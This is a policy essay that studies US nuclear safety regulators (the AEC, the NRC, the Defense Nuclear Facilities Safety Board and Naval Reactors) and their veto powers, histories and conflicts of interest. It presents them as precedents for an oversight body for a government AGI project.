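# Safety regulators of US government nuclear programs as precedents for an AGI safety body

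## What a safety veto is, and who oversees American nuclear programs

Since the Second World War, the United States government has built, run or promoted nuclear technology for electricity, weapons and warship engines. Accidents in this work can kill people, and the government has usually wanted the work done fast. It therefore has to make a dangerous program succeed and also decide when to stop it. It has tried four arrangements for handling these two jobs. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) promoted nuclear technology, ran much of it and judged its safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors that others own. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (Safety Board) advises the Department of Energy about its weapons plants. Naval Reactors, the office that runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, keeps authority over safety inside the program.

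People planning for a government project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at almost all intellectual work) look to these bodies because the same government would sponsor, build and judge secret and dangerous work. The nuclear agencies have tried several approaches to that problem over decades.

### The terms

An operator is the agency or contractor that runs a hazardous program and is responsible for its output. At the Pantex Plant in Texas, where workers assemble and take apart nuclear weapons, the operators are the Energy Department and the contractor it hires to run the site.

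Self-regulation means that an operator sets and enforces its own safety rules. The weapons plants are still self-regulated by law. In the Safety Board's statute, Congress calls the Secretary of Energy the plants' "operator and regulator" (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2023).

A license is permission that an operator must obtain before starting an activity and that the regulator can suspend or revoke. A utility needs an NRC license to run a power reactor, granted for a term of up to 40 years (Ponangi and Lutz, 2025, *U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD*).

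A recommendation is weaker than a veto because it is formal advice that the operator must answer but may reject. The Energy Department rejected the Safety Board's 2019 recommendation for changes at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which handles tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in warheads.

A technical authority is an office inside a program that makes the final decisions on technical standards and safety. Naval Reactors is the technical authority for the reactors that power American submarines and aircraft carriers.

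An overseer has a veto if it can keep an activity from starting or continuing and the operator cannot overrule it alone. When the NRC withholds an operating license, the company that built the plant may appeal, sue or lobby Congress, but it may not start the reactor on its own authority. The word "alone" is necessary because Congress can take away any American agency's powers. A license requirement creates a veto, and a technical authority can hold one within its program. A recommendation is not a veto, though an operator may well stop work because of one, either because it agrees or because refusing publicly would be too damaging.

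The legal standard for most of these decisions is "adequate protection" of public health and safety. Applying it takes a great deal of judgment, which is one reason it matters so much who decides.

### Six conditions of a veto

A power that exists on paper can still fail in practice. The six conditions below were devised to compare these agencies and don't come from an established test or a statute. If one is missing, an operator or a president can ignore the safety body, deprive it of resources or bypass it.

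A veto needs *legal force*, meaning that an order to stop binds the operator and a court can enforce it. Otherwise the safety body can only offer an opinion, which a manager who is behind schedule can ignore. Congress deliberately withheld this force from the Safety Board. The Board reviews the design of each new defense nuclear facility (an Energy Department site that is used for weapons work or its waste and falls under the Board's statute) before construction starts, but neither its objections nor its silence may delay construction. The Board also writes no regulations for the department and imposes no penalties on it, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress.

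Under a rule of *no work without prior approval*, the operator loses time when a review is delayed, so it has a reason to hand over its analysis early. If work may instead go on until somebody objects, the safety body has to find the hazard, make its case and act before the harm occurs, and the operator gains from each month this takes. The rule also matters when the safety body's office is empty, because work that needs approval then waits, at least in principle, while work that needs only the absence of an objection carries on.

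Neither power is of much use without *access to the facts*, because a safety body can't forbid a procedure it doesn't know about. By law the Safety Board is entitled to "prompt and unfettered access" to the people, places and information it considers necessary, and the Secretary may refuse information only to someone who lacks a clearance or doesn't need it for their duties. The department has recently refused much more than that. Lee (2026), a July 10 letter to Congress from the Board's only remaining member, Patricia Lee, lists eight explicit denials in the first half of the year and calls the access problems the worst in the Board's history. One result was that the Board could not review the electrical testers at Pantex, which workers rely on to protect nuclear explosives from stray electrical energy. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that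 the information withheld at the Nevada site includes schedules of highly hazardous activities and operational databases. The department explained some of its refusals, saying for example that papers were pre-decisional or went beyond the Board's mission. It also still shares a lot of information. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), an Energy Department presentation from April, says the Board usually receives more than 3,000 documents a year. But that count doesn't show whether the Board gets the documents it needs, and access to the facts requires that the safety body, not the operator, decide what it needs to see.

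*Secure membership* means that the people who hold the veto can use it without losing their jobs, and that their seats are filled when they leave. Lawyers tend to concentrate on dismissal, where the usual protection is for-cause removal, a rule that an official may be dismissed only for stated faults such as neglect of duty. A president can also disable a board without dismissing anyone, by leaving seats empty. The Safety Board has five seats and a quorum of three, the number of members who must be in office for it to act formally. It lost its quorum in January 2025, when terms ran out and no replacements came. When Thomas Summers left that October, Lee became the only member, with a term that ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). She was still the only member in July 2026, and the Arms Control Association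 faults the White House for not nominating enough members in *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), a briefing from November. Both parties have neglected the Board, which had also fallen below its quorum under President Biden, as Malone notes in *Nuclear weapons safety oversight in decline with Trump, Biden inaction*.

A safety body also needs *its own experts and money*. If it has to borrow engineers from the operator, it will tend to adopt the operator's view of the risk, and if the operator's backers control its budget, they can shrink it without disputing its findings. For a sense of scale, GAO counts about 110 staff at the Safety Board, about 65 percent of them in technical posts, for roughly 100 facilities at 10 active sites. The law caps the staff at the equivalent of 130 full-time employees, and Congress authorizes the board's funding one year at a time.

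Last, the operator must have *no way round* the veto. A veto loses much of its value if the operator can reach the same goal by another route, such as moving the work to an agency the regulator does not cover or giving the activity a different legal label. Whoever sets the regulator's jurisdiction therefore decides how effective the veto is. Nuclear law contains many such limits on regulators' jurisdiction. Some have a legitimate purpose, such as protecting military secrets, and the existence of a limit does not prove that anyone has used it to escape scrutiny.

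These strict conditions measure only the power to stop work, and a body without that power can still be useful. The Safety Board, for example, had no power to order design changes at a waste treatment plant at Hanford, in Washington state. Malone recounts that in 2010 and 2011 its technical staff verified whistleblowers' warnings about the plant, and that the Board's intervention led to changes in the design.

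### From one commission to several agencies

Congress created the AEC in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and put it under civilian control. The commission took over the laboratories and factories of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. *A Brief History of the Department of Energy* puts the project's peak workforce at 130,000 and its spending by the end of the war at $2.2 billion.

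A second Atomic Energy Act, in 1954, made commercial nuclear power possible and gave the AEC responsibility for both encouraging the new industry and regulating its safety. By 1974, the AEC's regulation had come under such strong attack that Congress decided to abolish the agency (NRC, *Our History*). President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11 of that year. Two agencies replaced the AEC on January 19, 1975, with the NRC taking over licensing and regulation and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) taking over research, development and the weapons complex (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). ERDA and two other agencies merged into the new Department of Energy on October 1, 1977.

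The 1975 split therefore separated promoter from regulator only for commercial reactors. The weapons plants passed from the AEC to ERDA and then to the Energy Department, and the agency that ran them remained responsible for their safety. Congress created the Safety Board, an outside body, in September 1988. By then the Cold War was waning, and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had shaken public trust. GAO writes that lawmakers doubted the department could keep its own operations safe without independent oversight. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began operating as a semi-autonomous agency within the department, and it now runs the weapons program.

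Naval Reactors began as an AEC program serving the Navy and moved with the rest of the government's reactor work to ERDA and then to the Energy Department. In 1982 President Reagan set out its authority in Executive Order 12344, which Congress later wrote into statute. The Navy and the NNSA share responsibility for it today.

### Who oversees what today

The table gives the division of authority as of December 2026. It draws mainly on Ponangi and Lutz and on the Safety Board's statute.

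| Activity | Operator | Who decides on safety | Form of control | Role of outside bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial power reactors | Utilities and other private owners | NRC | License | The NRC is itself the outside body |
| Weapons plants and defense waste sites | Energy Department, including the NNSA, and its contractors | Secretary of Energy | The department's own rules and approvals | The Safety Board may recommend |
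| Naval reactors | Navy and NNSA, through Naval Reactors | Naval Reactors | Technical authority inside the program | Exempt from NRC licensing and outside the Safety Board's statute |
| Research, test and demonstration reactors authorized by the Energy Department | The department's contractors, or private developers working with it | Energy Department | Case-by-case authorization under the department's rules | No NRC license; the Safety Board has a role only at defense nuclear facilities |
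| Reactors authorized by the Defense Department | A military service or its contractor | Defense Department, when the president so directs | Military permit or authorization | No NRC license |

In this scheme, who authorizes a reactor matters more than what kind of reactor it is. As of 2025, the NRC regulated 94 commercial power reactors and 29 research and test reactors, a type that universities and hospitals often operate. But the High Flux Isotope Reactor at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho, both at national laboratories, have never gone through NRC licensing. Oversight of military projects also varies. Ponangi and Lutz report that a small reactor planned for Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska will need an NRC license, while the Energy Department is authorizing Project Pele, a mobile military reactor, and the Army's Janus program will run on Army permits.

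The Safety Board's jurisdiction also has gaps. It does not cover the transport of nuclear explosives and nuclear material, or the safety of the weapons themselves, although the Board is allowed to see weapons information that it needs for its other work.

More reactor projects are crossing from one row of the table to another. In August 2025 the Energy Department chose 11 reactor projects from 10 new companies for authorization under a pilot program, an unprecedented pace for the department. Some military reactors may also sell surplus power to the public grid, and it is unsettled when a military reactor becomes a commercial one. In October 2026 the NRC adopted a final rule on designs that the Energy Department or the Defense Department (which the executive branch now calls the Department of War) has already authorized. Companies applying for a commercial license may use analyses and test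 data from those demonstration reactors. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), they must still show that they meet the NRC's requirements and identify any difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

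## The Atomic Energy Commission as its own safety regulator

Until the 1974 Act broke it up, the AEC made nuclear weapons, encouraged companies to build reactors and judged whether those reactors were safe. Its leaders knew that critics saw a conflict of interest, but they defended the arrangement for nearly twenty years, and some of their reasons were good.

### The case for a single agency

The AEC answered to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a panel of senators and representatives. While drafting the 1954 Act, which made the agency responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power, some of the committee's members considered giving the two jobs to separate agencies. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1997), a history first published in 1984, explains that Congress kept them together because a conflict of interest seemed a smaller problem than those separation could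 create. Nuclear experts were scarce, and two agencies would have competed for the same people. A separate regulator might also have worked against the developers before there was any industry to regulate.

William Mitchell, the AEC's general counsel, and Harold Price, the lawyer who ran its licensing division, set out a fuller defense in December 1956. They argued that good engineers wouldn't want to work for an agency that only regulated, because they would lose touch with the research that kept their skills current. Inside the AEC, the safety reviewers could consult its physicists, chemists and metallurgists every day and knew its laboratories firsthand. Mitchell and Price also thought that one body should weigh the dangers of nuclear power against its benefits and answer for the result to Congress, the president and the public. Chairman Lewis Strauss made the same case to Congress and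 called for "singleness of administration".

The commission also cared about speed. Early in 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby told his colleagues he feared that "this great benefit to mankind will be killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

People outside the agency found much of its case against a separate regulator convincing. The Joint Committee's staff agreed in 1957 that these arguments were strong for the time being, but expected them to weaken once nuclear power became a commercial business. President Kennedy said in 1961 that he saw a "fair balance" between development and regulation.

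Secrecy was another reason for the AEC to regulate safety at its own weapons plants. The 1946 Act created a special category of secret atomic information and required a security investigation of everyone who worked for the AEC or its contractors. The people who already had clearances and understood the processes were the ones running the plants.

The AEC built reactors, but it also created a demanding safety review on its own. In the late 1940s it set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee under the physicist Edward Teller. The committee asked the designers of each reactor to imagine the worst possible accident and show how their equipment would prevent it. Its members then tried to think of a worse one, and if they found one that was plausible, they judged the designers' analysis inadequate. Mazuzan and Walker call this the first attempt in any major industry to foresee accidents instead of learning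 from them. Teller recalled that friends who wanted faster progress nicknamed his group the "Committee for Reactor Prevention". But the committee could only advise, and the commissioners did not ask it how to balance safety against the rest of their program.

### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 a group of companies called the Power Reactor Development Company applied for a permit to build a reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from central Detroit and 30 from central Toledo. The reactor, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, was a sodium-cooled fast breeder, a type meant to make more fuel than it uses. The AEC's only comparable experience came from EBR-I, a small experimental reactor whose core had partly melted on November 29, 1955. The nuclear reaction in EBR-I had tended to speed up as the fuel got hotter, and nobody had firmly established why. A large reactor with that property could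 run out of control.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had replaced Teller's group, reported on June 6, 1956 that there was not enough information to give assurance that the reactor could run at that site "without public hazard", though it did not call the design unsafe. It wanted proof that the behavior seen in EBR-I could not recur, better evidence that the containment would withstand a meltdown, and a larger effort on EBR-II, a successor the AEC was still designing.

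Members had approved the letter unanimously, but they disagreed about whether the proposed experiments would settle their doubts. Harvey Brooks, one of the optimists, put his own confidence at about 95 percent and that of some colleagues as low as 50. Even he worried about the lack of a prototype. He wrote that a technology this new would probably bring serious surprises, many of them in details that looked trivial. He thought the committee should take the most cautious view of the hazard and leave the commissioners to decide how much risk to accept.

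The commissioners already had commitments other than safety. On June 28, with the permit still under review, Strauss told a House subcommittee that the company would break ground on August 8 and that he planned to attend. The next day Commissioner Thomas Murray, who was asking the same subcommittee for more research money, read out the advisory committee's conclusions. Senator Clinton Anderson, the Joint Committee's chairman, then demanded the full letter containing them. The AEC sent it but asked that it be kept confidential, and the Joint Committee returned it. The AEC also refused to give the letter to the governor of Michigan, although Price had already given the company a copy. The AEC released the letter in October and admitted that asking for confidentiality had been a mistake.

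Price's staff agreed that nobody could yet show the reactor would be safe to run. They recommended a construction permit anyway, because the company would need a separate license before operating the plant and they expected the company to solve the problems by then. The commissioners approved the permit three to one on August 1, with Murray opposed, and left the split out of their press release. Commissioner Harold Vance conceded that they would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

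Vance's remark is the clearest evidence in the case that the AEC's duty to promote nuclear power affected a safety decision, but it doesn't show that the commissioners overrode their experts. Rogers McCullough, who chaired the advisory committee, told its members a week later that he thought the commissioners had not gone against the committee's advice, since the AEC intended to tie its research on fast reactors to the project.

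Three labor unions with members in the area challenged the permit, partly over safety and partly because organized labor wanted publicly owned utilities to have a larger role in nuclear power. The AEC held a hearing and reaffirmed its decision in 1959, according to *Atomic Energy Law*, a case note in the Michigan Law Review. In 1960 a federal appeals court set the permit aside in *International Union of E., R. & M. Wkrs. v. United States*, holding that the AEC had to find that the plant would be safe before authorizing its construction, not only before allowing it to operate.

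The Supreme Court reversed that ruling on June 12, 1961, in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers*. It upheld the permit, which allowed the company to build the reactor but not to run it. Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, dissented. He noted that the Act required a finding of adequate protection for license applications and treated a construction permit as a license. If a regulator waits until a plant is finished to decide whether it is safe to run, any refusal comes after the owner has spent the money to build it. The AEC would also have had to refuse a project that it had encouraged.

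On October 5, 1966, a loose piece of metal inside the Fermi reactor blocked the flow of sodium, and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt, and the plant released no abnormal amount of radioactivity. The accident was closer to the trivial-looking surprise that Brooks had predicted, and was not caused by the unstable heating that had most troubled the committee. It supports Brooks's view that the builders should have had a prototype, but one accident that did no harm outside the plant cannot prove that the 1956 vote was wrong.

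### The internal separation of 1961

The Fermi dispute led Congress to make the licensing process more public. In 1957 it made the advisory committee a statutory body, required it to publish a report on every power and test reactor, and required public hearings. That December the AEC also relieved Price's division of its promotional tasks. But Price still reported to the general manager, who ran the AEC's development and production work.

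Early in 1961 Commissioner Loren Olson proposed that regulation no longer report to the general manager. Olson argued that regulation could not get the attention it needed because thirteen officers reported to the general manager. He also thought it unwise for people with operating and promotional duties to supervise regulators. The general manager, A. R. Luedecke, objected that a separate chain of command would duplicate support staff and burden the commissioners with coordination. The commissioners sided with Olson, partly because they feared that the Joint Committee would otherwise impose something worse. In March they made Price director of regulation, reporting directly to them.

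This removed one source of pressure on the safety staff, whose supervisor was no longer responsible for delivering reactors, but the five commissioners still had to both promote the industry and judge its plants. In 1962 Congress let the AEC set up licensing boards that included technical experts, but the commissioners appointed the members and could review their decisions. The Joint Committee's staff had first suggested a board appointed by the president, whose licensing decisions would be final, but the committee gave up that independence to get the AEC's agreement.

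The regulators also depended on others for much of their evidence. In the Fermi case, Price's division could not do its own research and relied on the company, the advisory committee and the AEC's reactor development division. Moving him up the organization chart did not give him control of the AEC's research on reactor safety. Two former AEC lawyers, William Berman and Lee Hydeman, concluded in a University of Michigan study published that March that only complete separation was acceptable. The Joint Committee's staff thought this too extreme for such a young technology.

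In June 1963 the regulatory staff moved out of the AEC's headquarters to an office building in another Maryland suburb. A shortage of office space had made the move necessary, but Mazuzan and Walker also see it as a sign that the agency wanted some distance between its regulators and the rest of its staff.

### Calvert Cliffs and the emergency cooling hearings

During the 1960s a growing number of critics charged that the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety, siting and the environment were too weak, according to the NRC's *History*. Two of the best-known, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, worked at the AEC's own Livermore laboratory. From 1969 they argued that small routine releases from reactors could cause cancer and genetic damage. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* recounts that the AEC yielded in 1971 and proposed stricter limits. Dissent from within the agency's laboratories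 was evidently not enough to change the rules without a public campaign.

The *Calvert Cliffs* case concerned a wider duty under the National Environmental Policy Act, which from January 1, 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. Reactors heat the rivers and bays from which they draw cooling water, and the AEC had long maintained that it had no formal responsibility for such ordinary environmental harm. Its new rules required a licensing board to consider environmental questions only if an outside party or a member of the AEC's staff raised them, and the AEC put off applying the law to many cases until March 4, 1971.

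On July 23, 1971, a federal appeals court struck down important parts of the AEC's environmental rules in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission*. The judges wrote that the AEC could not "sit back, like an umpire" and wait for others to raise environmental issues, but had to examine them itself at every important stage. They accused the agency of a "total abdication of responsibility". They also called its reading of the law "crabbed" (Resources, *Calvert Cliffs*). The AEC then had to reconsider permits and licenses from before March 1971.

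*Calvert Cliffs* shows how the AEC treated a duty that would slow licensing when nobody was forcing it to act, though the case offers little evidence about whether the agency could judge a reactor's safety. The ruling also shows that self-regulation of commercial reactors had limits by 1971, since a citizens' group could take the AEC to court and win.

The dispute over emergency cooling concerned the AEC's main safety job more directly. If a large pipe breaks and a power reactor loses the water that cools its fuel, an emergency system has to add more before the fuel melts. In early 1971 researchers in Idaho tested this on an electrically heated nine-inch model core by letting the cooling water out and then injecting the emergency supply. Steam pressure inside the vessel blocked the flow, and about 90 percent of the emergency water never reached the core. The result showed that the designers'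 calculations needed better support, but not that real systems would fail, because the model was far smaller than a power reactor.

The AEC issued interim standards that year and held a public hearing on them from January 1972 to July 1973. Ford and Kendall (1974), in *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems*, list the participants: the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, a consortium of eighteen utilities and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups. The hearing board consisted of AEC employees. The advisory committee did not take part. Its chairman, C. P. Siess, wrote in *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972) that it would advise the public only in written consensus reports, so neither members nor staff should participate. As a result, nobody at the hearing could question the AEC's most prestigious safety advisers about their disagreements.

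Engineers from the AEC's own laboratories at Oak Ridge and in Idaho testified that they doubted the interim standards. Some of the Idaho engineers also said that the reactor development division, which funded their work, had pressured them to limit what they published about unsolved safety problems.

Price's successors could warn that they lacked evidence about safety, but the AEC's reactor developers decided whether to pay for the research. The AEC had planned a test reactor in Idaho, called LOFT, to study what happens when a reactor loses its coolant, but the project fell far behind schedule. Over the objections of the regulatory staff and the advisory committee, the AEC moved money from LOFT and other research on the safety of existing reactors to breeder reactors, its main hope for the future. In its *Report on Water Reactor Safety Research* (1972), the advisory committee reminded the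 AEC's chairman that it had asked in several earlier reports for this safety research to have high priority.

In December 1973 the AEC announced new requirements for emergency cooling. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader had meanwhile asked it to shut down twenty plants or reduce their power, and the AEC had refused. An appeals court upheld the refusal in *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975) despite testimony that contradicted the agency's findings. The court decided only that the AEC had acted reasonably under the law. Whether emergency cooling would work as predicted remained uncertain until LOFT began its nuclear tests in late 1978, when the fuel stayed cooler than the models had predicted. The critics had probably overestimated this danger, but the AEC had licensed a generation of large reactors without this evidence.

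### The weapons plants to 1988

All these disputes concerned civilian reactors, where the law gave outsiders hearings, published reports and a right to sue. People who lived near the weapons plants had far fewer ways to challenge the AEC. At Hanford, tanks of highly radioactive waste leaked, and Mazuzan and Walker fault the AEC for failing to detect the leaks immediately or act promptly to correct them. For a decade after the 1974 split, the plants' new operators continued the AEC's practice.

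The explosion at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in April 1986 drew attention to the N Reactor at Hanford, which made plutonium for weapons. Like the Soviet reactor, it used graphite to slow neutrons and had no containment building. The Department of Energy said throughout the crisis that all eleven of its larger reactors were entirely safe, but Energy Secretary John Herrington still asked for outside advice. GAO reported in 1986 that the department had ordered two further studies of the N Reactor, one from a group of consultants and the other from the National Academy of Sciences.

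Two of the six consultants urged the department to close the N Reactor immediately and permanently, unless that would threaten national security. According to Physics Today, members of the panel thought that even after an overhaul the reactor would probably remain vulnerable to a runaway reaction and a hydrogen explosion, perhaps worse than the events at Chernobyl. By then the department had dropped its claim that all its reactors were safe. In December 1986 it announced that it would shut the N Reactor for safety work. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Chernobyl-Like Reactor in U.S. to Shut Down* that the department had also ordered two plutonium plants at Hanford to close after lapses in safeguards and security. The closures halted all production of weapons-grade plutonium there. Officials described the reactor's shutdown in January 1987 as temporary, but the reactor never produced plutonium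 again.

The National Academy's review, *Safety Issues at the Defense Production Reactors*, went beyond Hanford and covered four of the eleven reactors, all of which made material for weapons. The reviewers, many of whom knew commercial or naval reactors well, visited the sites and read the department's orders, incident reports and audits. In October 1987 they found that the department had failed to assure the reactors' safety and could not rule out a severe accident. Neither the department nor its contractors fully understood how the reactors would behave in such an accident, according to *The Nation* (1987), a news summary in the Los Angeles Times. Department officials accepted many of the criticisms.

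James Watkins, who became energy secretary in 1989, later admitted that the weapons complex had worked in secret, devoted itself to production and shown no real sensitivity to the environment. A panel he appointed to examine the department's health research reported that witnesses at every meeting had questioned the research's credibility. By then Congress had created the Safety Board.

### How much the conflict of duties explains

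Any regulator would have been tempted to make some of these mistakes. Nobody in 1956 had run a fast breeder of Fermi's size, and a separate agency might also have let construction begin while the research went on. Congress was pressing for reactors too, and an independent regulator would have faced the same pressure. At the hearing where Strauss mentioned the groundbreaking, the House subcommittee's chairman was berating him because, in the chairman's view, other countries were overtaking the United States. Several of the AEC's fiercest critics on the Joint Committee wanted the government to build more reactors, faster.

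The AEC's conflict of duties mattered most in how the agency handled its doubts about safety. In the Fermi case, Vance counted the delay to an important program as a reason to approve a reactor whose safety he could not yet establish. In the cooling dispute, the science was immature partly because the AEC had spent its money on something else. Ignorance and the conflict of duties therefore overlap as explanations, because an agency that both promotes and regulates nuclear power can decide how much it will learn about the hazards of its own projects.

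Habits of secrecy that had some justification in the weapons program also shaped how the AEC handled papers about commercial power plants. The letter it withheld in 1956 contained no military secrets. When the Joint Committee asked that autumn for safety reports on two other commercial reactors, Strauss worried that Congress might then demand sensitive papers about weapons testing and other work that affected public health. The AEC handed over the advisory committee's reports only as an exception. A civilian regulator without a weapons program would have had less reason to worry about setting a precedent.

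Secrecy and Cold War demand for plutonium were probably larger causes of the safety problems at the weapons plants, where the department had few outsiders to answer to. But those conditions still held in 1986 and 1987, when outside experts with security clearances took little more than a year to find serious gaps in the department's knowledge of its own reactors. Secrecy had not made such a review impossible, and the department had not ordered one of this kind until the Chernobyl reactor exploded. Self-regulation cannot be the whole explanation either, because Naval Reactors also regulated its own secret work throughout the Cold War and had a much better record.

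The AEC had more power over commercial reactors than most safety bodies get, measured by the six conditions of a veto. Nobody could legally build or run a reactor without its approval, and it had the experts, money and access to secret information. But the people who held that power were also responsible for making the program succeed, and no reorganization below them changed that.

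## The 1974 split and the licensing power of the NRC

In 1974 Congress put reactor licensing under commissioners who were not also responsible for developing reactors, a separation the AEC's internal reforms had not achieved.

### The case for a separate commission

Many lawyers had argued that the AEC could not be trusted to enforce rules that would slow its own program. Gross (1976) reviews their criticism in *The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*. Some objected that the same five commissioners still controlled both promotion and regulation, and others thought the industry had captured its regulator.

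The senators who rewrote the bill had more practical reasons, which they set out that June in the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974). One was that regulation would get more of the commissioners' attention. The AEC's development work was many times larger than its regulatory work, so its commissioners left daily supervision of licensing to a director. Commissioners responsible only for regulation could supervise licensing themselves.

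Another was money. The committee called the AEC's regulatory division "weak and undernourished". It had 1,400 of the agency's 7,439 employees, and in fiscal year 1974 it received $54 million of the $386 million that the AEC had for regulating and developing civilian reactors. That share had grown from under 4 percent in 1969 to 14 percent, but the AEC also expected the country's 43 power reactors to become 1,000 by the year 2000. (There are 94 today.)

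The committee also wanted the regulator to be able to investigate safety questions for itself. President Nixon's bill would have left the new commission dependent on outside contractors and on the staff of ERDA, the agency that was to inherit the AEC's research. The senators instead gave it a research office and guaranteed it access to ERDA's laboratories. They were responding to the dispute over emergency cooling, in which the AEC's developers had decided how much safety research to pay for. The change only partly solved the problem, because the AEC's 54 safety research staff were managers, and contractors did the experiments, mostly in government laboratories that would now belong to ERDA. The NRC would choose the questions and pay for the work, but ERDA would own most of the equipment.

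In 1956 the AEC's lawyers predicted that good engineers would not work for an agency that only regulated. That objection was much weaker by 1974, because the AEC had hired a large staff only for regulatory work. According to the NRC, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed by then that separate agencies should promote and regulate it. Supporters might have agreed partly because, as the Senate committee warned, a serious accident or theft of nuclear material could be a catastrophe for the industry as well as the country.

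### How the Act passed

The reorganization began as a plan for energy research. In March 1971 Nixon asked Congress to create a Department of Natural Resources, which would have controlled the policy and funding of the AEC's research but left the AEC in place, still responsible for licensing. Congress did not act. On June 29, 1973, Nixon proposed instead that a new agency, ERDA, take over the AEC's laboratories and most federal research on other kinds of energy, and that a separate Nuclear Energy Commission license reactors.

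That autumn the energy shortage became a crisis. In a televised address on November 7, Nixon asked Congress to act immediately on ERDA and the licensing commission and leave the rest of the reorganization for later. Administration witnesses told the Senate committee that delay would hold up a five-year, $10 billion research program. Before the end of the year, the House passed its bill, sponsored by Chet Holifield, a longtime supporter of the AEC.

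Environmental and citizens' groups feared that ERDA would favor nuclear power over all other energy sources, because most of its people and money would come from the AEC. They also wanted a strong regulator. The Senate Committee on Government Operations recalled the AEC's chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, to respond to them, and then changed the bill's provisions for both ERDA and the regulator. It added a rule against ERDA giving any energy technology unwarranted priority.

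Nixon's bill would have renamed the AEC as the licensing commission, kept its regulatory division as it was and let the sitting commissioners stay on without a new Senate vote. The senators required every commissioner to be confirmed for the new job, created the commission's research office and extended licensing to more of the government's own reactors. They also wanted nuclear companies and their suppliers to report dangerous defects or face penalties, and a version of that duty became law.

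By October hardly anyone in Washington opposed the bill. Voteview's *93rd Congress > House > Vote 976* records that the House approved the final text by 372 votes to 1. The White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), the file of advice that President Ford received before signing, lists the AEC among the agencies that recommended approval, even though the bill would abolish it. The Defense Department had no objection.

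The energy crisis probably explains the timing of the split better than the safety dispute does. Critics had been attacking the AEC's licensing for years, and the *Calvert Cliffs* judgment came in July 1971, but the White House proposed a split only when it wanted the AEC's laboratories as the base of a general energy agency. The safety dispute had more influence on the new regulator's form. Without it, the Senate would have had little reason to turn a renamed AEC into a body with its own research and newly confirmed members.

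The budget office's memo to Ford listed 7,124 employees and $4.2 billion for ERDA in fiscal year 1975, and about 1,900 employees and $140 million for the NRC. Of the AEC's employees, 6,320 went to ERDA and 1,970 to the NRC. ERDA also took over about 85,000 contractor employees in the AEC's laboratories and factories. The NRC therefore began with almost a quarter of the AEC's staff but a budget one-thirtieth the size of ERDA's. According to Wellock and Boyle, the NRC and ERDA's successor, the Energy Department, survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s.

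### Weapons work stays as it was

Weapons and other military work were the largest part of ERDA's planned budget, at $1.54 billion, slightly more than all the civilian energy programs it would take over from the AEC. The Senate Committee on Government Operations expected ERDA to do this work under the AEC's security rules and in much the same way. The committee asked for a one-year study of whether to move the weapons programs to the Defense Department, but it did not ask for an outside safety regulator.

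The senators wanted ERDA's assistant administrator for environment and safety to inspect and audit the whole agency, including the security of material and facilities in the weapons program. They called this "especially imperative" for ERDA's noncommercial nuclear work because the licensing commission would have no jurisdiction there. But that official worked for ERDA's administrator, who was also responsible for producing the weapons. Harold Price had been in much the same position under the AEC's commissioners after 1961. The Act kept ERDA responsible for the safe operation of its own facilities.

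The argument for splitting the AEC applied at least as strongly to the weapons plants, where the agency both set production targets and judged the hazards. But the political pressure for the Act came from disputes over commercial power plants.

### The government facilities that need a license

Two provisions in Section 110 of the Atomic Energy Act set the boundary between the two systems. The first exempts from licensing the facilities that contractors build or run for the AEC, and now for its successor, the Energy Department. The second exempts reactors that the Defense Department acquires for military purposes with the president's authorization, and their use by the department or its contractors.

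Section 202 of the 1974 Act (42 U.S.C. § 5842) narrows the first exemption by requiring an NRC license for five kinds of Energy Department facility.

| Facility | When it needs an NRC license | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration liquid-metal fast breeder reactors | When they supply a utility's system or serve to show that the design is suitable for commercial use | Breeders that serve only for research |
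| Other demonstration reactors | On the same terms | Reactors that existed when the Act took effect |
| Stores for high-level waste from licensed activities | When this is their main use | Stores mainly for other waste |
| Long-term stores for the department's own high-level waste | When Congress has authorized them expressly for that purpose | Stores that serve research and development |
| Plants making mixed plutonium-uranium fuel | When the fuel is for a licensed commercial reactor | Plants for research, testing or demonstration |

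In 1978 Congress told the NRC to study whether licensing should cover more of the government's radioactive waste, but it has amended the list to add facilities only once, in 1998, when it added the fuel plants.

None of these rules depends on how dangerous a facility is. A reactor making plutonium for bombs needs no license, while a smaller one that supplies a utility may need one. The Senate committee wanted licensing to apply to projects that would lead to commercial "as distinguished from" research use. It wanted this partly to help the industry, because NRC staff who gained early experience with a new technology could license the commercial version faster.

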